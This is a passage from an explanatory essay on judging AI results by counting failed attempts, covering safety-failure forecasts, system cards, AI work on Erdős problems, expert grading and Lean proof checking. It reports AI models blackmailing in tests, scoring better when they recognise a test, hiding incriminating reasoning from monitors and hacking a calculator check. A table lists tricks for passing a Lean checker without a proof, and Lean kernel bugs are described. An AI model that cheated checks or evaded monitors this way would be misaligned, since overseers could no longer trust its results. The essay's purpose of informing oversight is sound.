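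In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. In the following made-up example, the exponent falls by a quarter each time, from −4 to −3 and then to −2.25:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 | forecast |
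| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

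Even with a margin of error as wide as a factor of ten, these forecasts are far more informative than "no failures in 900 tries". Most of them concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The method also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, but real attackers adapt. The largest deployments in the experiments were a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to ten million would go beyond what the researchers checked.

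### Picking the reassuring samples

Developers can select in the opposite direction, showing only a model's best responses. A model that complies with half of all dangerous requests still refuses 500 out of every 1,000, which gives its developer more than enough examples for a safety presentation. Those examples prove that the model can refuse, but not how often it does.

Even when every run is counted, finding no misbehaviour can be much weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four advanced models acting as coding assistants. But two of the models frequently refused to engage, and a refusal gives little evidence about what the model would have done if it had accepted the work.

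Developers can also train a model on situations that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the blackmail study. When the examples also showed ethical reasoning, misbehaviour on three such tests fell from 22% to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on similar scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so its original score partly reflected its recognition of the test.

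### Reporting rates in system cards

Some recent system cards report failure rates on realistic work, and some report unflattering results. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour compared with an earlier Claude model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is much better evidence than a handful of transcripts because it gives the number of tasks, draws them from actual work and uses the same measure for both models.

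*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI makes and checks such simulations. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. After the release, it counts again in real traffic. In 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so seven times. Models suspected a test about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real traffic.

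The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but which occurred at 35.2. OpenAI could discover this 21-fold error only because it had fixed its forecasting procedure in advance and measured the same behaviour afterwards.

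Astra's headline result of "half as many" flags is a ratio, so it would be equally true of 2 flags against 4 or 2,000 against 4,000. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff and may differ from what the public asks for. A behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur about once in 18,000, or more than 500 times in ten million. The flags also include only what the graders recognised as misbehaviour. Transformer reported that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models and can keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. If graders therefore miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, some of the apparent improvement reflects weaker detection.

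## Seven hundred Erdős problems: what people had to throw away

Almost anyone can see whether a model's email contains a blackmail threat, but far fewer people can tell whether a proof is correct, and fewer still whether it is new. Selecting among AI outputs in mathematics therefore takes scarce experts' time. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full count of what such experts had to discard.

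The problems came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected more than a thousand of them on a website that marks each as open or solved. A problem marked open may already have been solved, because the label means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, spent a week running an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open.

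### From 700 problems to 13

Aletheia has a built-in checker, also a language model, that judges whether a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is correct. It passed 212 of the 700 responses. Mathematicians on the team, most of them not specialists in the relevant field, then cut these to 27. They worked fast and accepted that some of their judgments would be wrong. Finally, specialists went through the 27 carefully and asked outside experts when they were unsure whether a result was new.

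Of the 212 responses, 12 were too ambiguous to grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, which left 13 that correctly addressed the intended problem.

Only four of the 13 appear to be new results, and two of those settle only part of a problem. The team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. For five of the others, Aletheia had found a published solution and cited it. For the remaining four, it had produced its own argument, but people later found an earlier one in print. The number of new results had once been nine. It was five when the paper came out in January 2026 and four after a revision in February. Every reduction happened because people found earlier work,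 not because of mistakes in the mathematics.

Nobody graded the 488 responses that the AI checker rejected, so its miss rate is unknown. If just 2% of them were good, the checker threw away about ten good answers, nearly as many as the 13 it let through. Even if the team had graded 60 of the rejected responses at random and found no good ones, there could still have been around 20 among the rest. The miss rate hardly matters to a team that wants some solutions and has few graders, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know how often Aletheia can solve such problems.

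The checker's false positive rate, on the other hand, was at least 22%, since it accepted at least 137 flawed responses and rightly rejected at most 488. Counting proofs of the wrong statement as flawed raises this minimum to about 28%. When good answers are as rare as they were here, a rate that high means most accepted responses will be bad, which is what the graders found.

Human graders disagreed too. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to Erdős-1051, the most interesting of the four new results. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because a key step rested on "standard comparison theorems" without further detail. The five argued about it and never agreed. For the paper, the team instead used the output of a different run on the same problem, which amounts to a second draw. They disclosed this and promised to publish both outputs.

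### Three denominators

The study supports several success rates, and they differ by a factor of eleven.

| Out of | Correct for the intended problem (13) | Apparently new (4) |
|---|---|---|
| 700 problems attempted | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 200 responses that people could grade | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| 63 technically correct responses | 20.6% | 6.3% |

The rates out of 700 measure the yield of the whole process, including its filters, so they are the ones to use when deciding whether to run such an agent on another long list of problems. They are also lower limits on how often Aletheia itself produced good answers, because the checker may have discarded some.

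About one in fifteen of the 200 responses that the AI checker passed correctly answered the intended question. The checker still saved mathematicians work, because without it the rate would have been as low as one in 54.

The rates out of 63 show how much is left to do once the logic is right. If a perfect judge of logic had replaced the AI checker and the human graders, four out of five proofs it accepted would still have missed the point of the problem, and about 94% would have contributed nothing new.

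### Right proof, wrong problem

Once Feng and colleagues knew a proof was correct, they still had to find out whether somebody had already published the result and whether the problem statement was the one Erdős meant. They found this the longest and hardest part of the job.

Searching the literature is hard because there is no definite point at which to stop. A reader can finish checking a proof line by line, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a paper that uses different terms or mentions the result in passing. For example, a 1981 paper answered Erdős-1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have known that they were solving an Erdős problem. Erdős-397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. The researchers also couldn't rule out that Aletheia had learned a published argument in training and reproduced it without credit,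 which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Some of the 50 misdirected proofs addressed statements that had lost a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own writing. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia picked the wrong one because nobody had told it which conventions Bloom's site uses. The team could presumably have avoided many of these failures with a better prompt, so they are weaker evidence about the limits of the agent's mathematical ability than the 137 flawed proofs are.

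Erdős-75 shows both difficulties. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with links between some pairs. The question is whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable number) to give linked points different colours, while every large enough finite piece of it contains many points with no links among them. Specifically, for any ε > 0, every large enough piece with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no links among them. Aletheia answered yes with a correct proof, which followed almost immediately from a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020.

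A second DeepMind model answered a stronger question that Erdős had asked in a 1995 paper. One step of its argument was invalid, and the team repaired it with an extra assumption. The team then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper that Erdős had written with two colleagues. The team searched the model's logs but could not tell whether it had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

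Outside experts then pointed out that the listed problem was not the intended one, which made the matter moot. Bloom's site had copied it accurately from the 1995 paper, but Erdős had misstated his question there. The correct version of the stronger question also limits the whole graph to ℵ₁ points, and the second model had used a larger graph. Checking the proof against the listed statement could not have caught this, because the proof matched the statement.

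### Successes are announced and failures are not

Feng and colleagues featured the discarded responses so prominently on the advice of Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom quote the remark in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that the announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also objected that companies often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

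In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had resolved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company faced a backlash because some of its researchers had presented these as breakthroughs. Finding lost solutions is still useful. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since that October, mostly through literature search.

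Hobbyists ran into the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, fed batches of problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. The two had also learned to word their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. Discarded wordings also count as attempts, but hardly anyone records them.

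Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician, and Mehmet Mars Seven tried to supply the missing number with a public database of attempts, most of them by GPT-5.2 Pro. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that the database showed a success rate of one to two percent, with the successes concentrated among easier problems. That is reassuringly close to Aletheia's 1.9%, but the comparison is loose because the two efforts used different models and standards of success.

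On the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model claimed a solution. Volunteers later assess the claims and add labels such as "incorrect", "known" or "technicality". The last is for an answer that fits the wording of a problem but not its intent.

### How fast the figures aged

These rates describe models from one winter. On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős-728, a question about divisibility, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. The revised paper by Feng and colleagues lists eight full solutions by AI systems, including two from their own group. In May, a second DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It attempted only problems that somebody had already written out in formal logic.

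On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, which Erdős proposed in 1946, limits how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed it. The model's counterexample used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended a human paper with this result to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

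OpenAI said that the result came from testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many. The disproof stands regardless, but without the number nobody could say how the model was likely to do on the next problem. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, each at a cost of under $2,000, again without saying how many problems it had tried. Willison (2026) remarked the same day that there was no news on how many problems the company had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

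OpenAI did say how many problems its model was given for its next and much larger release. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced a collection of results from about 4,000 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counted 722 papers in 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems attempted, roughly ten times Aletheia's rate for new results. This comparison probably understates the progress, because the 4,000 problems came from most areas of mathematics and included some of its most important open questions. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal.

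Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14, together under 5%. Nearly two thirds of the responses that Aletheia's checker passed had been fundamentally flawed. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's figures cover proofs it had already chosen to publish, while Feng and colleagues counted before choosing. Still, the trend is clear. Bloom had picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems still open in August, and 17 of them had been solved by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

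### First Proof: ten problems and thirty referees

A group of mathematicians took a different approach with First Proof, a series of tests in which they choose the problems before any system tries them. The first round, in February 2026, was an informal experiment without official grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done without human help. For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

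For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had recently solved in their own research but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. This avoided most of what had made the Erdős study so laborious, because the person who posed each problem could say what it meant and there was a known solution for comparison. The organisers also dropped two candidate problems after preliminary AI tests showed that the answer followed quickly from existing literature. In the same tests, which had a 30-minute limit, AI solved none of the remaining ten, so these were somewhat harder for AI than a random sample of such problems would have been.

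Four systems had 24 hours and one attempt each. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three on top of public models. One system was missing an answer because of a technical fault, which left 39 submissions. Thirty experts, three for each problem, graded them without knowing which system had written each one. At least two experts read each submission.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, given to solutions that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This figure measures coverage, because it counts the systems' best result from up to four attempts at each problem, as judged by specialists. The best single system got six or seven of the ten basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, so pooling the systems' attempts added little. The referees were impressed by a new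 approach in one solution to a problem on random processes. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The referees often found solutions that worked through the routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest one with a phrase such as "standard arguments". The five graders of Erdős-1051 had also split on this point. Several solutions to one problem closely followed a published paper by the problem's contributor, some down to the labels in the proof, without proper credit.

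Experts didn't always agree here either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took a set of proofs with undisputed grades from this round. It excluded one error-prone system's solutions and every solution on which the referees differed, which left 16 of about 30. Some of these disagreements were small. On the first problem, one referee called a solution essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions.

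A third round in October tested five systems on ten problems. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, got nine right and GPT-6 Astra got seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). MerLean got four and Siege got three, but Siege had declined to submit anything on five problems. MerLean therefore solved more of the ten problems (40% against 30%), while a larger share of Siege's submissions were correct (60% against 40%). If wrong proofs waste experts' time, Siege may be the more useful of the two, because it discarded some of its own failures before anyone had to read them.

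The second-round referees met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 submissions. If all thirty worked both days, they spent about 60 days of expert time in total, or a day and a half per submission. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its ten solutions for $117, about $12 each, and even the most expensive system cost $4,799 in total. Checking was still quick compared with finding a proof by hand, which had taken the contributors anywhere from a few hours to several months, but it was slow and expensive compared with having an AI write one.

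Leaving out the experts makes a much larger test affordable. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave each up to three attempts by successively stronger GPT models. All three attempts at a conjecture typically cost about three dollars. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and a fresh copy of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84% of them. If those reviews were right, AI had settled just over half of the conjectures.

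Aletheia's record is a reason to be cautious about that figure. Its checker was also an AI model, and only 6.5% of the answers people could grade were correct for the intended problem. The models in the newer study were far stronger, so the true share is surely higher, but some of their answers still missed the intended problem. One model refuted a graph theory conjecture with a single-point graph, which the model itself called a "literal counterexample". Another conjecture was refuted with the trivial group, which has only one element and which the conjecture's proposers had probably not thought to exclude.

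## Proofs checked by computer: when checking is easier than finding

Experts spent up to a day and a half on each First Proof submission, and Aletheia's AI checker accepted far more bad proofs than good ones. Mathematicians can avoid both problems by requiring proofs in a form that an ordinary computer program can check. Selection then works almost perfectly, although people still have to make sure the program is checking the right statement.

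### What Lean does

A formal proof includes every step down to the axioms, even those that mathematicians writing for colleagues leave out because their readers can fill them in. Each step follows by a fixed rule of logic. Such proofs are so long that people check them with software called a proof assistant. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

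A Lean user writes a statement in Lean's programming language and then a proof of it. Lean treats the statement as a type, a description that some objects fit, and the proof as an object that should fit it. A part of Lean called the kernel checks the fit by applying its rules one step at a time. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. The kernel would reject the appeal to "standard comparison theorems" that divided the graders of Erdős-1051, because the writer would have to name each theorem and show that its conditions hold. The writer can cite many theorems from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 results that the kernel has already checked.

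Until recently, writing proofs that a computer could check was too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI can now do most of the writing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines generated in 11 days.

A check this strict makes selection reliable even when almost all samples are wrong. Suppose one sample in a million is a correct proof. A checker like Aletheia's, which accepted at least 22% of bad answers, would pass about 220,000 bad proofs for every good one. If the false positive rate were one in a billion, 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be good. At a rate of zero, every accepted proof is correct however rare correct proofs are, and if the model can't find a proof, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. Failed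 attempts then cost money but do no other harm. The number of attempts still matters for judging how capable or expensive a model is, but not for deciding whether to believe the theorem.

### FrontierMath Erdős: 340 attempts, two solutions

The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean in this way for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures Thomas Bloom chose from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Earlier tests based on open problems had mostly asked for a concrete object, such as a graph with some unusual property, because a program can check one easily. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Proofs in prose have no such generator–verifier gap, but writing the statement in Lean creates one. A model could succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation.

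Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, Erdős-1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because the attempt had cost $405 at the model's actual prices. Researchers who want an impressive headline can easily forget a cost rule like this after seeing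 the result.

The other 337 attempts produced nothing that passed, and no mathematician had to read them. By contrast, checking Aletheia's 212 accepted answers took a team of graders.

Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought the total to five conjectures and the cost to more than $220,000. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture, all four at another, two of four at Erdős-1, and one of three at each of the remaining two. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. Success rates vary widely between problems, so a 3% average is a poor guide to any one of them. A few failures also don't show that a conjecture is out of reach, since a model that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

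This check rejects some good answers. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it, particularly if the argument relies on results that Mathlib lacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean. The scores may therefore understate the models' mathematical ability considerably, but this does not make the accepted proofs less reliable.

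### Ways to pass without a proof

A model under pressure to pass might look for a way around the check. Epoch AI therefore used Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, which treats each submission as a possible attempt to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom describe six ways to pass without proving the conjecture, and how their set-up blocks each one:

| Attempted trick | What blocks it |
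|---|---|
| Edit the local copy of Lean, its library or the statement | Only the text of the submission leaves the model's workspace, and Comparator uses clean copies |
| Hide code in the submission that runs during processing and changes the verdict | Comparator processes the submission in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and reaches its verdict outside it |
| Prove an easier statement that resembles the conjecture | The statement has to be identical to a trusted copy |
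| Keep the statement but redefine a term in it | Every definition behind the statement has to match too |
| Assume the conclusion as an axiom, or leave a gap marked "sorry" | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off the kernel or slip a theorem past it | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

Redefinition is perhaps the hardest of these for a human reader to notice. If a submission redefined "prime" so that no number was prime, any claim about all primes would become trivially true, even though the wording of the statement would be unchanged.

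### Trusting the checker

None of these defences helps if the kernel itself is wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker.

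*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong. The kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition, and an outdated version of nanoda had an unrelated bug that let the same expression through. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

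Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt second checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because people were hunting for those bugs and nobody had yet used them to announce a false theorem.

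Ordinary proofs don't trigger the kernel bugs in de Moura's report. To exploit one, a submission has to bypass Lean's normal input checks and send a malformed definition straight to the kernel, which a model will hardly ever do by mistake. Lean's false positive rate is therefore close to zero for honest errors but could be much higher for a system that searches for bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reported in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked. Training could change this, since a model rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for every successful exploit.

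Lean's developers have responded by adding checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with the software. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and proved that, under standard assumptions about set theory, con-leche never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is somewhat circular. Still, a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different flaws. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

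### Stating the right theorem

Even a perfect kernel certifies only the statement as written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a^n + b^n never equals c^n. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It therefore can't be proved, but in a test like FrontierMath Erdős, which also accepts disproofs, a model could refute it in one line and get credit for disproving Fermat's Last Theorem.

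The statements in FrontierMath Erdős are short enough for people to check. Fifty came from a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. When it published the benchmark, Epoch AI said that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

Other statements are much longer. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. A paper and its code can also differ. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean"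 beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving either. Bloom made that judgment in advance, by choosing only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. This is a large part of why the benchmark takes so little work to grade. Feng and colleagues had to work out what each problem meant, and whether the answer was new, after the AI had answered. Bloom assessed 68 questions once and doesn't have to repeat that work for each new answer. Mathematicians still have to understand the answers, and Adamczewski and Bloom write that the five solutions have not yet been properly digested. They also write that the benchmark tests solving problems, not finding them.

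### Errors that human readers had missed

Formal checking can also show how well human readers checked a proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math, an AI company, directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

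Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions. There were also 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, about one per 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for one particular group, and Axiom repaired the argument with help from the experts Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself was true.

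For 40 years, specialists overlooked an invalid step in one of the most important proofs of the last century. They were still right about the conclusion, which suggests that experts judge whether a result is true more reliably than they check each line of its proof. That is less reassuring for an overseer who has to rely on the details of an argument.

In the Lean version, people need to read only about 5,600 lines, or one in 7,700, which contain the definitions that give the final statement its meaning. But according to Xena, as of mid-November nobody was known to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that they are right is that Lean accepts the proof. If a definition excluded a real simple group, the list would be incomplete and no proof could exist. This reasoning is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because the statement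 that every simple group is on the list would stay true if the list had extra entries.

### P, NP and what counts as a checkable problem

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking is easier than finding. They call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid.

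The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Each condition has a form such as "A or B or not C". Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the conditions. With 100 variables there are more than 10^30 settings, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all. Better methods exist, but nobody knows a polynomial one. Every other problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial method for 3-SAT would give one for all of NP.

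The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly (Cook 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*). Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. In a suitable logical system, the question "does this statement have a proof of at most n steps?" belongs to NP, with the proof as the certificate.

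### Wentworth's objection

In a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the conclusion that checking is easier than finding in general, and that people can therefore supervise AI systems that outperform them. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than finding among those problems.

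Wentworth's counterexample uses computer programs. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since it can just print a word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the intuition comes from everyday life rather than from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Christiano also argued that people can reject whatever they can't check. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches doesn't need a better ruler, because they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that stops and gets one whose behaviour depends on a deep question in logic can ask for another.

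A different commenter pointed out that Turing's result concerns a single method that works for all programs, while an overseer has to judge only the plan or program at hand. That is a good reply to the halting example, but it doesn't answer another example from the comments. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product may find it extremely hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if whoever made the number also supplies the primes. An overseer can require similar evidence with an answer, just as Lean requires a proof.

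Wentworth answered that rejecting unclear cases won't help against an adversary, who will look for cases that seem clear but aren't. On this view, peer review looks easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Christiano replied that a meaningful chance of catching each fraud is enough for delegating work. He added that even a well-hidden security flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so AI systems could help with the search. Another commenter doubted this was enough, because confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none are left.

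Christiano's rule works if overseers know when they can't tell, and the disagreement seems to be about whether they do. Lean comes close to meeting this condition, because it rejects a proof with a missing step however plausible the rest looks. Human readers often feel sure about arguments that are wrong, and then they have no reason to ask for another answer. An overseer who follows the rule must also give up every good answer that nobody can show to be good. That is acceptable for theorems if enough of them have checkable proofs, but some important decisions may have no checkable option.

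Wentworth later described the main difference between his and Christiano's views of AI as whether checking is easy in general. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that if it is, then delegating work to others, including AI systems, is generally viable too.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The size of the gap between checking and finding is also less certain than many researchers assumed. Since 1999, much of the theory of hard problems had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis.

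Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's method replaces the exponent cn with one that grows roughly like n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. With natural logarithms and an unknown constant ignored, the factor multiplying n is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.63 for a trillion. The discovery matters a great deal to the theory, but this formula alone suggests little practical benefit.

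Finding solutions to 3-SAT is therefore easier than researchers had assumed, while checking them is as easy as before. P versus NP remains open, because the new running time is still far above polynomial. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true. The case for supervising AI by checking its answers is no weaker, because the gap between finding and checking narrowed only by making finding easier, which doesn't make checks less reliable.

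The refutation is also an example of such a check. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core method on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The paper doesn't say how many other attempts failed, but that doesn't matter for the truth of the result, because both companies provided Lean proofs. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof but already considered the hypothesis dead. The page for Anthropic's paper describes the extent of human understanding as "some parts". Other researchers published simpler versions within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could thus accept the result before working to understand it.

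### Five conditions for an easy check

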